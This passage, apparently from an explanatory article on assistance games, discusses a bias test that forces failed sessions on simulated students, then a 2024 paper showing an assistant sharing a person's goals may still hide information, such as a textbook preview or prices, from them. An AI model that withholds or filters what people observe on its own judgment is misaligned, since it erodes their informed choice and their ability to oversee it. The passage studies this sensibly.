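The same test can miss a static bias. Suppose a student overlooks half of their successes but recognises every failure ($u = 0.5$, $v = 0$). Sessions that work 80% of the time seem to work 40% of the time. This student and an unbiased student whose sessions really do work 40% of the time both see a forced failure as a failure, so they react in the same way. It is still an open question which interventions would reveal static biases with $v$ above 0, and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

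The test also burdens users, since an unbiased user had to endure about 16 forced failures in the first version and 10 in the second. For the student, that could mean more than a week of deliberately useless sessions to check for a bias that the test would not correct. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for real use. They would prohibit invented outcomes and allow tests only with consent, where little is at stake and the evidence is real. All of their users were simulated, and real people might stop choosing an option because they were annoyed or had lost trust in the system.

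### When a helper gains by hiding information

A test that falsifies outcomes interferes with what the person observes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that an assistant in an assistance game would sometimes do this for its own reasons, even though it shares the person's goal. The paper studies games in which neither player sees everything and finds several such reasons.

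An assistant can have an incentive to hide information when people make random mistakes. Suppose a student chooses between two textbooks according to the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$. The first book is always better, by either 1 point or 9 points with equal probability, and a preview would show which. If the preview shows a difference of 1, the student picks the worse book 27% of the time. If it shows 9, they almost never do. Without the preview, the student expects a difference of 5 and picks the worse book less than 1% of the time. Hiding the preview cuts the average loss from about 0.13 points to 0.03, so an assistant with exactly the student's goals will hide it.

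An assistant may also interfere to learn what a person prefers. If a shopper always takes the cheaper of two products, hiding the prices would reveal which one they like better. Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason to interfere disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences.

Interference can be part of the best policy even when the person makes no mistakes. An assistant that knows which versions of a program will run on a user's computer might remove the others from the list so that the user can safely choose any that remain. Most people would call that help, but mathematically it is the same as hiding the textbook preview. A rule against all interference would therefore also prevent some useful assistance. However, a shared goal alone doesn't guarantee that the person sees what they would want to see.
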